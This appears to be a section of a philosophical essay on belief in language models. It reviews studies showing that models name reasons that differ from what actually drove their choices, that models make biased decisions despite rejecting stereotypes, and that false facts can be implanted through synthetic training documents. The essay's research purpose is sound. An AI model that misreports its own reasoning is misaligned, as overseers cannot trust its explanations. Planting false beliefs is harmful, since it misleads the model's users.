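Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for adherence, and *β*₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on adherence, and the drugs are equally durable. The contributions are 1.2, −0.9, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 1.1 and give A a 75% chance of being chosen. Efficacy contributes most in A's favor, so if the model chooses A and gives "adherence" as its reason, that doesn't match the inferred reason.

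The researchers tested four families of small models, each with and without reasoning, on choices between drugs, public policies and pieces of software. On new problems, the formula matched the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Asking the models to score each attribute separately raised the match only to 61.3%. The match ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy.

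The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% overstates how badly the models explained themselves. Freedman and Toni took the inferred reason from the option that the formula predicted, even when the model chose the other one. In those cases, a sensible reason for the model's actual choice couldn't match the inferred reason. Without those cases, the match rate rises to about 76%. But some matches are easy, because often only one attribute favours the chosen option.

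Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were similar in size. When the researchers based the inferred reason on the option the model actually chose, the model named a different attribute in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where those contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

To test whether the mismatches mattered in practice, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the inferred attribute differed from the one the model had named, removed one of the two from the description, and asked again. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Across the main study, answers to two versions of the same problem differed about 27% of the time, so some of these changes would have happened anyway, but the inferred attribute still clearly had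 more effect on the choice.

Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", after a view that believing something means having stable patterns in what one says and does. Their results don't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, because the two studies used different questions. A question about the probability of kidney disease is about the patient, while a question about which attribute mattered most is about the model's own decision. A model can answer the second question by judging which attribute ought to matter.

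### Stereotypes that a model rejects when asked

The contrast between answers and decisions is sharper with stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues studied eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), published in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, the model correctly said so 98% of the time.

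The researchers then used a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with words. They gave the models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each. To score a reply, they added the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtracted 1. Scores therefore run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with two arts subjects and five sciences. That reply scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

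In a second task, on decisions, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give the management workshop to Ben. Across the eight models, the word task and the decision task each showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though not the same 19. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

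These biases aren't implicit beliefs in the philosophical sense, because a model can pair "girl" with "literature" without having stored anything that implies women are worse managers.

The word task is best understood as measuring associations, which link two ideas without claiming anything about them. Someone who answers "pepper" to "salt" isn't expressing an opinion that could be true or false. Pairing "girl" with "literature" could reflect a belief that girls are better at it or that more girls study it, or just knowledge that the stereotype exists. Since the model has to write something after every word, it could also be guessing what pattern the user expects. Bai and colleagues describe their method as an indirect measure of associations and note that a model with no such bias might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

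The decisions are harder to dismiss, because acting on a proposition is one sign of believing it. A model that regularly gives the management workshop to Ben acts to some extent as if it believed that men are better suited to management. But the task forces the model to treat Julia and Ben differently, so a very slight association could lead it to make the same choice nearly every time, even if it considered them equally able.

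GPT-4 was less biased when it didn't have to compare people. When asked about one person at a time, it agreed that female students should study science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. If it firmly believed that women are unsuited to science, it should have agreed much less often. This suggests the association mostly acted as a tie-breaker, although the remaining difference fits the stereotype.

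Bai and colleagues also found that a one-point increase in GPT-4's word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a biased decision. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. After writing "Julia" next to "wedding", it may have given her the wedding workshop partly to be consistent. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that a lasting belief caused both.

Further tests could help settle whether the bias is a belief, because beliefs respond to relevant evidence and support further inferences. Researchers could tell the model that Julia has managed a large team for ten years and Ben has never managed anyone, then see whether it still chooses Ben. They could also ask it, in separate conversations, to predict how participants would rate a management workshop led by Julia and the same workshop led by Ben. Lower predicted ratings for Julia would be better evidence of a belief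 about her ability than the choice between workshops.

For now, I would call the word pairings associations and treat the decisions as a case between association and belief, like that of Ellen, who states a rule of Spanish grammar but regularly breaks it. The bias harms a job applicant who loses an interview because of it, whether it is an association or a belief.

### Facts implanted by training

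In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted beliefs in a model, which gave them more control than they would have had with stereotypes, where nobody knows exactly what the model learned. They wrote descriptions of worlds in which a false claim was true, for example that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. A language model turned each description into about 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these together with ordinary web pages.

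They compared this method with stating the false claim in a system prompt and with editing the model's weights directly. They used 24 claims, from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance rather than the square. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one. The table summarises the results for the prompt and the documents.

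| Test | In the cake example | Claim in the prompt | Claim learned from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ask an open question about baking temperature | Usually states it | Usually states it |
| Indirect task | Ask for a recipe page, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget | Usually uses it, unless the claim is obviously false | Usually uses it, unless the claim is obviously false |
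| Challenge | Tell the model that it has learned something false, or argue with it for four turns | Often gives it up | Usually keeps it, though less reliably if the claim is obviously false |
| Truth probe | Compare its activations with those for known truths | Usually classified as true | Usually classified as true |

Editing the weights directly consistently worked poorly. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, as with GPT-J and the Eiffel Tower.

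The indirect tasks come closest to measuring a belief that nobody has asked about. If a user requests a recipe page and the model writes 450 °F, it has relied on the claim without being asked whether it is true. The bakery budget is a stronger test, because the model has to work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner. But both tasks need the information, unlike a summary of an email, which doesn't need the length of April. The judge also skipped ambiguous replies, so the results don't show how often the claim failed to come up.

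The challenges could distinguish a claim in the prompt from one learned in training, but the indirect tasks and the ordinary truth probe could not. When told to say what it actually believed, a model with the claim in its prompt often returned to the truth, which suggests that it had accepted the claim for the purposes of the conversation. The truth probe had still classified the claim as true, which supports Friedman and Duede's worry that such probes may detect acceptance rather than belief.

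Challenging a model with arguments measures how firmly it holds a belief, which is closer to the weight of a credence than to its level. A model that gives up a belief when challenged may still have held it, just as a reasonable person gives up a false belief when shown good evidence against it. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for longer about its implanted beliefs, up to about 1,200 tokens, it rarely gave them up. That shows that the beliefs were stable, but also that the model was poor at finding its own mistakes.

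The results of the measures differed most clearly on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The model trained on this claim used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text containing the law and asked what was false, it correctly identified the law as the error. The model evidently had access to both the true and false versions, and the request determined which one it used. However, the model could also infer from the researchers' question that the text contained an error.

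In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained more sensitive probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. These probes could also distinguish all but the most plausible falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They caution that this doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claims. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

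The same method could test what a model relies on when it summarizes an email about a payment. Researchers could train the model on documents stating that April has 31 days, then give it an email saying that payment is due 14 days after 20 April. If its summary gave the deadline as 3 May instead of 4 May, the model would have used the implanted belief before anyone asked about the calendar. If it then rejected the claim when asked to find the error in a text about April, its answer would be correct about the calendar but would misrepresent the belief it had used in the summary.
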